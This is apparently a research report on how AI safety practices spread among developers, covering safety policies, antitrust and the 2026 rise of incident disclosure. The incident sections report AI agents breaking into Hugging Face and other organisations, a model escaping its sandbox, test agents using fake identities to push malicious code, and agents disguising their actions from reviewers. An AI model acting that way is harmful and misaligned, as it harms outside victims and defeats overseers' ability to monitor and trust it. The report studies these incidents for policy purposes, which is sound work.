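Whether AI safety policies had reached a critical mass of developers before the Seoul summit depends on which companies are counted. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had policies by then. They were less than a fifth of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, but they are half of the Frontier Model Forum's six current members. All three were critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a norm that left them out would not have covered many of the most capable models. None of the twelve companies that now have policies is Chinese, which may matter more as Chinese models improve.

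Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study in which a contested practice spread after a staunch opponent adopted it, because others concluded that the argument was over. Meta's chief executive publicly opposed the American plan for an AI regulator, so by the same reasoning, rivals might take more notice of Meta joining a standards body than of a founder's membership.

A norm's content may also affect how well it spreads. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, some scholars think the norms that spread best are clear and specific ones, and those against bodily harm to innocent people when the chain from cause to effect is short. A link to an older prohibition also helps, as the ban on poison helped the ban on chemical weapons. Biological weapons, which already carry a strong taboo, are among the dangers that AI policies most often cover. Meta's and G42's policies don't cover automated AI research,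 where the route to harm is longer and more speculative. This pattern fits the theory, though the two companies may have judged that danger less likely.

| Process | Who adopts | When | In what words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the powerful | Companies that depend on the body applying it | Near a deadline or a change in the law | Those of the regulator or customer |
| Imitation under uncertainty | Companies unsure how to manage the risk | Soon after a rival they admire | The rival's, including parts that suit the imitator badly |
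| Shared training | Companies whose staff come from the same research community | As those staff gain influence | The community's technical vocabulary |
| Norm life cycle | Those whom campaigners persuade, then others who want to count as responsible | Slowly, then in a rush | Contested at first, then increasingly standard |

The entries about wording are inferences from the mechanisms. They are also hard to test on AI companies, because companies that never looked at each other's drafts could still use similar wording if they had all read METR's proposal.

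### The civil service study

The best-known test of these ideas is a 1983 study of American city government by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker. Between 1880 and 1935, many cities replaced patronage, under which the winning party gave municipal jobs to its supporters, with civil service rules such as competitive examinations. Tolbert and Zucker recorded when cities adopted the rules and tested whether characteristics such as a city's size and share of immigrants predicted adoption. Some states required their cities to reform, while others let them decide.

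Civil service reform spread quickly among cities whose state required it and gradually among those that could choose. Before about 1915, the characteristics of a city with a choice helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters were trying to solve their own particular problems. Those characteristics no longer predicted much among later adopters. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that people had by then come to expect a properly run city to have civil service rules.

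Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, later developed the result into a general account. At first, a few similar organisations independently devise a practice to deal with a problem. As a consensus forms that the practice is valuable, the adopters become more varied and their characteristics predict adoption less well. The versions they adopt should also become more alike.

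Even the problems that early adopters of civil service rules wanted to solve were partly political. Tolbert and Zucker note that campaigners for the rules often came from elite families who had lost control of local office to political machines with immigrant support. Those families saw patronage as a problem partly because they no longer controlled who got the jobs.

The inference about later adopters is also open to doubt. A characteristic can stop predicting adoption because cities have begun to care about legitimacy, or because their needs have changed in ways nobody measured. Kennedy and Fiss studied the adoption of quality management by American hospitals and found that early and late adopters alike expected gains in both efficiency and legitimacy. If that holds more widely, there may be no clear shift from one motive to the other.

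### Running the same test on AI

A researcher could repeat the exercise with frontier safety policies, using a sample that included developers that could have published a policy but didn't, such as the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list. For each company, the researcher would record how its models scored on tests of dangerous abilities, whether it sold to governments and whether it released its model weights, all before adoption. An event-history analysis would then estimate what raised the chance that a company without a policy would adopt one in a given month. Edelman (2017) used this method in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* to study grievance procedures in 52 American organisations. If the civil service pattern held, technical need would predict adoption before Seoul but not afterwards.

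Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all training models near the limit of capability at the time they published their policies. The nine companies that published policies later were a more mixed group, including Cohere, Naver and G42.

But twelve adopters are too few to show much. Suppose six of them were close enough to the frontier to have an obvious need for a policy. If the companies had adopted in random order, the first three would all have come from those six about one time in eleven, so that pattern is weak evidence. An analyst who tried ten unrelated characteristics with the same odds would probably find at least one that fitted as well by luck.

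Most of the later adopters had signed the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline, so they resemble the cities whose states required reform more than those that could choose. They had no obvious technical need to adopt, so they may have done so because they valued legitimacy, or only because they had promised. The signatories that published nothing may therefore be more informative than the twelve that kept their promise.

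Tolbert and Zucker also had 55 years of data. Three years of data are enough to establish the order in which companies adopted a policy and to compare the texts, but not to show whether a policy survives after the people who wrote it have left.

### Who carries the practices

Staff are the most obvious way for practices to move from one company to another. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, Still and Strang found that an elite bank trying to learn from other firms copied highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives.

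AI developers often recruit from each other. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which the evaluator METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American government's testing institute.

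Employees who changed companies could have brought safety practices with them, but these moves don't show that they did. Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety policies before Leike changed employers. People who care about safety may also choose companies that already take it seriously. A better test would be whether companies that exchange many employees have more similar policies than companies that exchange few.

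Outside evaluators such as METR work with several developers at once. A tester who learns at one company how to draw out a model's full abilities can use the method at the next, within the limits of confidentiality. Technical procedures probably spread better this way than through published policies, which seldom contain enough detail to repeat a test.

Many of the people involved also belong to the same research community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and to the study of risks to human survival. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold the community together, and its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. The community is fairly close to what DiMaggio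 and Powell mean by a profession, although AI safety has no licensing examination.

Professional communities can also slow the spread of a practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study in which mutual fund firms with a strong group of financial analysts were slower to offer index funds, which went against the analysts' idea of good investing. Similarly, safety researchers might help testing spread but resist a weaker substitute for it.

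### Making a policy look like the solution

Contact between companies doesn't explain why some practices spread and others don't. Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, attach great weight to a step they call theorisation. Someone has to describe a failing that many organisations share and justify a particular practice as its remedy. This turns a local arrangement into a simple model that organisations with no ties to the original one can adopt. The justification may be moral, if the practice matches what people already think is right, or pragmatic, if it seems to work better than the alternatives.

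Greenwood and colleagues studied accountants in Alberta between 1977 and 1997, when firms that had mainly provided accounting services became general business advisers. The accountants' professional associations endorsed the change and urged members to adopt it. Greenwood and colleagues argue that associations do more than guard tradition, because they also give members a place to work out what counts as reasonable conduct, present the profession to outsiders, and monitor whether members comply.

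The Frontier Model Forum does the first two of these jobs. Its papers take arrangements that individual companies devised, such as capability thresholds, and present them to developers as general answers to a problem they all share, which is that they cannot know in advance what their next models will be able to do. A company that has never written a policy can start from those papers instead of working through the problem itself. The Forum seems to do much less monitoring. Nobody needs its permission to train a model, so expulsion would hurt a developer less than losing a licence would hurt an accountant.

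An association can make a weaker practice respectable in the same way. Under the marginal baseline for risk, a developer counts only what its own model adds to existing dangers. If the Forum endorsed that baseline, a company that relaxed its safeguards could say it was following accepted practice.

### What companies stand to gain

A company that expects regulation might also publish its own rules first, whatever its peers think proper, in the hope that legislators will accept them or at least start from them. California came close to doing this when it required developers to follow frameworks they had written themselves. The requirement suited companies that already had a framework, though that doesn't prove they planned it. Anthropic's campaign for a federal law is hard to reconcile with wanting to prevent regulation altogether, but it is compatible with wanting to shape it.

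Developers may also adopt safety policies to reassure customers. Few businesses can test a model for dangerous abilities, but any of them can check whether its developer has a policy. A policy written to win sales should cover what buyers worry about. Cohere's does, since it addresses insecure code and discrimination, so it is probably the clearest case among the twelve for a commercial explanation.

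Following common practice can also limit a developer's liability. When courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, they often consider what others in its industry do, so a developer that skips a test all its rivals run risks being held liable if something goes wrong. Matching rivals is not a complete defence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. Still, the incentive to adopt a practice grows as it becomes more common, which would produce the same late rush of adoption as a norm cascade. Published promises also create legal risks, as OpenAI has found in California.

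A stricter standard may also hurt competitors more than it hurts the company proposing it. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that an American fire-safety association would approve a plastic alternative, so they recruited new members to attend the annual meeting and vote the proposal down. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of them in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). David Sacks attributed a similar motive to Anthropic when he complained about "regulatory capture". But a voluntary policy raises costs only for the company that adopts it, unless a law, a customer or a standards body makes rivals match it. The wish to burden rivals therefore explains support for compulsory standards better than it explains the voluntary policies of 2023.

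Tolbert and Zucker offer a way to weigh these motives against norms. When organisations face similar circumstances, they argue, dependence on the same outsiders for money or other resources is enough to explain why they become alike. Norms help explain the similarity only when organisations in very different circumstances converge. By that standard, similar policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are weak evidence of norms. A similar policy at Naver, a South Korean internet company, should be stronger evidence because its circumstances differ more from theirs.

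G42 shows how hard the standard is to apply. It is far from the frontier, yet its policy has all nine of the elements METR looked for. It might have wanted to be seen as a responsible developer, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of a newcomer unsure of its standing. But G42 also relied on American chips, and US officials were worried about its links with China when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. A strict safety policy might have been one of the conditions for access to American technology.

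### Why rivals publish policies instead of signing contracts

Competition law makes it risky for rival developers to agree to slow a dangerous race. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. A pact to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit supply.

An agreement between rival developers to pause work may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. A court might treat a narrow agreement on testing methods more leniently than a pause, since American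 courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against their harm to competition. Informal encouragement from officials does not by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law. That could become a problem for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which the White House told to settle standards among themselves.

A company can publish its own safety policy without making an agreement with its rivals. They can read it and respond with their own, and under American antitrust law parallel conduct is not enough to prove a conspiracy. Similarly, each signatory to the Seoul commitments made its promises publicly and set its own thresholds.

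Competition law therefore favours the pattern that the industry has produced, with similar documents, separate thresholds and few joint obligations. The law doesn't fully explain that pattern, because companies that wanted to keep their freedom would have chosen the same form without it. It also doesn't stop a company from making its own promises precise, so it is a poor excuse for vague ones.

### Whether governments or companies led

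Accounts differ on whether companies were responding to governments or governments were ratifying what companies had already decided, and the order of events partly supports both views. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. In October, the British government issued guidance on frontier AI whose first recommended process was "responsible capability scaling". The Seoul commitments, the European code and California's statute came later. Political pressure thus came before the first policy, but much of what governments later asked for resembled what companies and METR had already written.

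Edelman's study describes an earlier case of this exchange, in which the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate and formal grievance procedures for non-union employees then spread. An employer's response depended partly on its size, its closeness to the public sector and whether it had a separate personnel department. Boxenbaum and Jonsson say of related research on equal employment law that organisations had considerable influence over what compliance meant. Edelman later argued, with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, that courts came to accept grievance procedures as a sign of fair treatment, so employers had helped set the standard by which judges assessed them.

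AI developers exerted their influence earlier than American employers did. The employers filled in the meaning of a vague law after it passed, whereas AI companies had written their policies before California required them to follow those policies. If Edelman's findings carry over, large developers with government customers and a separate safety team should respond fastest to new legal pressure.

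### Telling imitation from calculation

Copying can be a reasoned choice because, as Tolbert and Zucker point out, devising a new practice takes more resources than watching what happens to others who try it. They draw on economic models in which people decide in sequence, each combining their own judgement with what earlier people chose. Suppose a company's analysts slightly doubt that capability thresholds are useful. They see that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have them, assume that those companies had good reasons, and recommend thresholds anyway. The next company sees four adopters, although the fourth only followed the first three. Twelve policies may therefore reflect only a few companies' independent conclusions that thresholds work.

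Finnemore and Sikkink also reject a sharp division between norms and rational choice, because people carefully plan how to change what others want when they promote a norm. A useful test therefore has to be narrower and establish whether a company adopted a practice because it had assessed the benefits for itself or because others had adopted it.

The wording of safety policies could help show whether one company copied another. A company that copies may adopt definitions that don't suit its own products, and shared phrases should appear in one policy before the other. METR and SaferAI have compared what the policies contain, but nobody seems to have systematically traced phrases through successive versions. Microsoft's "medium" risk level resembles OpenAI's, which hints at copying, but this is only one case.

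Regular unpublicised testing would be better evidence than public testing that a company believes in the practice, because a company that mainly wants approval gains little from a test it never publicises. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI may be able to observe some of this testing and, if their agreements allow, report it.

A change in the rewards for copying would also help show why companies do it. The US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025, and METR still counted twelve company safety policies that December. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companies simply defer to Washington, because legal duties in Europe and California gave them new reasons to keep their policies at about the same time.

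The most direct evidence of why companies copied a safety practice would be drafts, minutes and legal advice from the months when each made its decision. Little of this is public, though California's suit against OpenAI could bring some of it out if the case reaches discovery. Even then, the recorded reasons might differ within one company in the same week, because its lawyers would probably have written mostly about liability and its safety researchers about danger.

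## How did disclosing and investigating incidents become expected?

Most of the evidence about why AI developers copy one another is in private drafts and minutes, but more of it is public in the case of incident reporting. Within about three weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each admitted that AI agents they were responsible for had acted against outside people or organisations. Some also explained what had prompted them to investigate.

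### Reporting before July 2026

Older reporting systems mostly dealt with harm from products already in use. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI established, had collected more than 2,000 reports of harm, but it did not cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Such databases were also fragile because they relied mainly on reports from citizens, volunteer data entry and inconsistent donations, according to *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A British report covered in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* had urged the government to make sure it learned of new harms from frontier AI through a reporting process and not from the news.

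Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other privately about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* justifies such channels by the need to get usable information to the right people in time, and those people don't necessarily include the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reported that details of the agreement's use were unclear, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it worked.

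In January 2026, California made incident reporting a legal duty for large developers. Senate Bill 53 gives them 15 days to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the law firm O'Melveny. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that developers' reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the office writes an annual anonymised summary for the governor and legislature.

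Most categories of incident count only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophe occurs. Another covers models that deceive their developers, except during evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists a change that limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, so developers do not have to report some near misses that an earlier version covered.

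The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Some proposals went further but still did not cover the incidents that changed the industry's behaviour, which happened during testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classed frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power as "security-critical" and called for mandatory reporting, but only of incidents after deployment.

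### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face, a victim, made the first announcement on 16 July, after detecting an intrusion and shutting it down. No one had yet connected the intrusion with OpenAI. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. It said publicly that it was responsible on 21 July. Hugging Face had published a technical post-mortem by the end of the month (Fortune, 2026), four weeks before OpenAI did.

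| Incident | Who made it public | Delay | Volunteered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Three days and eight days after the last attack | Partly: the victim had already announced the breach |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, 30 July | At least three months after the earliest case, six days after Anthropic found them | Yes, following OpenAI's disclosure |
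| Agents under test at AISI target real people and projects, 25–28 July | AISI | About a week | Yes |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters, September | About four months | No |

OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of a new norm, because Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack anyway. But the day before, OpenAI had also voluntarily reported that a pre-release model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

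Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 test runs, found three incidents within a day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, but its testing partner and the victims knew by then, so the story might have leaked.

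Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told California legislators that OpenAI's publication had allowed Anthropic to check its own logs of the same evaluations. Her testimony, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), is unusually direct evidence that one developer's disclosure caused another's.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows that the problem also occurred outside companies. It describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI published the case so that others could learn from it, though as a government body whose job is to find such behaviour, it risked less by doing so than a company with customers would.

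Meta had also disclosed an incident by 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same California hearing that the public knew about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases through voluntary disclosure, not legally required reports.

The German website is the exception. Mission Local (2026) reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to the May incident in September, after the company had spent more than six weeks explaining the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have known about the earlier case and chosen not to mention it, which would count against a norm of disclosure. Or its search of its own records may have missed the case, which would show how much disclosure depends on companies' own searches.

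### What the outside investigators could examine

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July METR proposed that companies keep systematic logs of agents' misbehaviour and open the most serious cases to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. As with frontier safety policies, METR had supplied a template that a developer then partly adopted.

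*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more data each time. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI also gave them free credits for its models, and they used roughly $400,000 worth.

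Six of the investigation's seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the attack.

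OpenAI supplied some of the missing information itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The admission was damaging, but no outsider had checked whether it was complete. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and their remit did not include confirming its claims.

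OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

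The material was also far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

Wijk and colleagues call the investigation an "excellent precedent". A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. Both views seem fair, since the investigation produced evidence that outsiders would not otherwise have had, but OpenAI decided which questions it would answer.

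Under its November agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI has less freedom to redact. The agreement covers a different kind of work, but its terms suggest that the rules for outsiders inside OpenAI are becoming firmer.

### What later disclosers copied

By the end of August, OpenAI's response consisted mainly of a public technical report, an outside investigation, and notices to the victim and the authorities. The company's report was 37 pages long and the independent one was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also been in contact with law enforcement and started sharing lessons with the American and British testing institutes.

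Anthropic and AISI quickly copied the public account and the notices. Anthropic described each of its three cases and promised to publish one redacted transcript. AISI released a 35-page technical report, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Both organisations also searched their older tests for similar behaviour, a practice that Anthropic had started and urged other developers to adopt.

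The parts of the procedure that an organisation could complete alone spread within days, but the outside investigation, which gave an outsider some control, took much longer. Anthropic announced that it was discussing a review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. That would go further than the OpenAI investigation, whose team could not query the main model involved. About a month later, Anthropic still described the review as planned. AISI also intended to use METR, but had not settled the scope when it published.

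OpenAI has also begun to make its emergency response routine. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes plans to centralise and strengthen incident handling. A permanent team with its own procedures would make future disclosure depend less on which executives are in charge, provided the team has the authority to publish.

### Why the law did not require a report

Snow told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under Senate Bill 53. The attack had not killed or injured anyone and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

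Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, thought the developers' voluntary accounts would probably be more useful than anything the state could get under the law. The law required less openness in this case than informal practice did, which supports her point. Even if the attack had crossed the threshold, OpenAI could have met this duty with a confidential report, and the public might have seen only a line in an anonymised summary.

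In September, Zaheed Kara examined these gaps in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from GovAI, which researches AI policy. He observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but European rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

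Kara recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. The Hugging Face case shows the need for both measures. The victim found the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and some of the transcripts that METR and Redwood later received were incomplete.

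Under his other proposals, developers would have to plan repairs after a report, someone would check that they had made them, and other companies would receive the lessons. Governments would also test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might write some of these rules for the industry, but it could not grant legal protection.

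Some developers support a wider legal duty. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has called for strengthening Senate Bill 53, and Guru told the hearing that officials should consider lower thresholds because one of Anthropic's incidents had involved a model below the frontier. The proposal may still be a good one, but a company that has already disclosed its failures has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

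### Learning from near misses

On 28 October the leaders of Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting of governments that had called for tighter control of frontier AI. Thirty countries had signed the original call, but the United States and China had not. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said afterwards that the participants had discussed incident reporting. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he suggested that interested countries start with a pilot programme to test secure ways of sharing information about serious failures and near misses. His model was international aviation.

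Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. An airline that hears from every pilot who nearly took a wrong turn on a confusing runway layout learns about the problem much sooner, and with far less harm, than one that waits for a crash. But people will not report their own mistakes if the main result is punishment.

American aviation separates the collection of incident reports from enforcement. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional, non-criminal violation if the person reported it within ten days. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and can compel people to hand over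 evidence.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition as of July 2025. Drawing on nine case studies of safety-critical industries and a review of earlier research, it also identifies the choices involved in designing any reporting system, including who receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made. Wong's outline would include near misses, but it leaves most of the other choices to the pilot.

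Not all of aviation's solutions will transfer. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies could have written a detailed report about a frontier model, and rivals would often guess which one. Defining a near miss is also harder. Agents under test often try forbidden things, sometimes because the test prompts them to, so a loose definition would make the serious cases hard to find among the reports. A strict definition would repeat California's mistake. An aviation-style system would need some way to decide which failures other developers could learn from.

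AI may suit the model well in one respect, because developers often run the same evaluations or hire the same testing partners, so a failure at one can point directly to a hidden failure at another. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement, for example, Anthropic's review had turned up incidents that had gone unnoticed since April.

### Who would blame a silent developer

Many outsiders would probably condemn a developer today if they discovered that it had hidden a break-in by its agents. Journalists were the first to raise the issue. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had revealed no similar events, but might still have had some. METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. Meta disclosed its own case within weeks, which is consistent with public pressure working but doesn't prove it.

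Advocates and officials have been more critical, although mostly about the attack and OpenAI's response to it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. Members of Congress asked for records, and California's lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling. OpenAI faced these complaints even though it was much more open about the incident than the law required, so its critics now seem to expect more than a voluntary account on the company's own terms.

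The developers have been gentler with each other. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other companies to review their tests, but it did not criticise anyone for staying silent. Wijk and colleagues also thanked OpenAI for giving them access. Finnemore and Sikkink treat praise as one sign of a norm, but this praise also suggests that peers still regard openness as generous, since people rarely commend a company for meeting a routine obligation.

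OpenAI's justifications suggest that an expectation of outside review is forming. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told California legislators several times that it did not want to mark its own homework. He evidently thought they would find a purely internal investigation inadequate. That gave OpenAI a reason to invite METR and Redwood, but the company still kept its own management out of their remit.

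Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. Publicity may have made disclosure easier, since an agent that can break into another company is also an impressive product. But it doesn't explain well why OpenAI admitted that it ignored warnings, or why Anthropic described attacks that used basic techniques against weak passwords.

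Disclosure after an agent breaks into someone else's systems seems to be a new norm among American and British developers and the people who watch them. The expectation is much weaker for failures that stay inside a company. Few of the 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit seem to have received their own public account. Outside investigation is even less established. One has been completed, and two others were only planned when the organisations involved last described them.

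### What the practice depends on

The early disclosures were major news partly because nothing like them had happened before. Companies could expect wide coverage of their candour if they disclosed an incident, and risked just as much coverage for hiding one. If agents misbehave every week, reporters will cover fewer cases and both incentives to disclose will weaken. Incidents may also become more serious, which would keep attention high, but near misses that harm nobody are unlikely to keep making the news.

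The number of organisations is also small. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR within a couple of weeks, and the OpenAI investigation alone took three people and several drafts. METR could not do that for dozens of companies. A small field makes it easier to notice which developers have said nothing. But when anyone can run a capable open model, a victim may never learn whose agent attacked it, and there may be no well-known developer to ask for an explanation.

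Investigators also need evidence they can read. Wijk and colleagues relied on transcripts in which the agents had written out their reasoning, and found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions the agents had deliberately disguised. The disguises were small and easy to spot. If models learn to hide more, or stop reasoning in words that people can follow, investigators would be able to establish much less, even if developers kept inviting them.

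The legal conditions for disclosure may already have changed. OpenAI published its report in August, and California sued the company in November. The state was investigating anyway, so the report did not necessarily cause the suit, but lawyers at other developers now have a reason to advise against publishing a detailed list of missed warnings. In American aviation, federal law keeps the safety board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, but AI developers have no equivalent protection.

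## How long do norms last once their basis has gone?

Developers have been openly disclosing incidents for only a few months, which is too short to learn whether the practice would survive a loss of press attention or a rise in legal risk. Social psychologists can study such questions faster by creating a norm with no basis, removing the people who introduced it and recording what newcomers do.

### A still light in a dark room

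Most of these experiments use the autokinetic effect, in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. Sherif (1937), in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, explained that this happens because the viewer can see no other object by which to fix the light's position. People who have to say how far it moved therefore rely heavily on what others say. Because they may not notice they are doing so, Hood and Sherif (1962), in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus*, thought the term "social pressures" could be misleading here.

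People are harder to sway when they can see the answer. Solomon Asch asked volunteers to match lines by length while planted participants all gave the same wrong answer. According to MacNeil and Sherif, only about 37% of the volunteers' judgements showed the group's influence.

To study persistence, researchers combine the moving light with what Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, call the replacement method. A group performs a task, a newcomer replaces one member, and the group performs the task again. Each replacement counts as one generation. Researchers plant people in the original group who give false estimates. These people leave one at a time, until the only members left to pass on the false standard are those who picked it up from others. Mesoudi and Whiten compare the replacement method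 to a business with frequent staff turnover.

### The first test, in 1961

Jacobs and Campbell ran the first experiment of this kind with the moving light. In one of their strongest versions, three planted participants in a group of four said that the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. Volunteers in groups without planted participants said about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell had expected that the strongest versions might produce a tradition that lasted indefinitely, but in all of these versions the estimates fell back towards 4 inches. Starting with more planted participants made little clear difference.

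Later accounts differ on how fast the decline was. MacNeil and Sherif call it a rapid collapse, while Mesoudi and Whiten say that significant evidence of the false standard remained for about four or five generations after the last planted participant had left. These descriptions can both be right, because a group whose estimates have fallen from 15 inches to 7 has lost the standard but still gives different estimates from a group that never had one.

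Jacobs and Campbell explained the decline partly by the newcomers, who each guessed a little lower than the people already in the room. A norm can fade this way without anyone rejecting it or even noticing the change. Suppose each generation closes a fifth of the gap between its predecessors' estimate and 4 inches. A group that starts at 15 inches has a gap of 11 inches, which shrinks to 8.8 after one generation and to about 3.6 after five.

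### MacNeil and Sherif's two false standards

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the 1961 standard had failed because it was so implausible. It was far from what people saw for themselves and allowed almost no variation, whereas people's own estimates usually spread over about 7 inches. Their new experiment used two standards, each 7 inches wide. Planted participants gave estimates between 9 and 15 inches in the moderate condition and between 15 and 21 inches in the extreme condition. Groups with no planted participants settled on a range of about 2 to 8 inches.

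Each group had four members, who each called out 30 estimates per generation. After each generation, a newcomer replaced one member during a five-minute rest. The groups with a false standard began with three planted participants and one volunteer. All the planted participants had gone by the fourth generation, and the experiment continued until eight generations had consisted entirely of volunteers.

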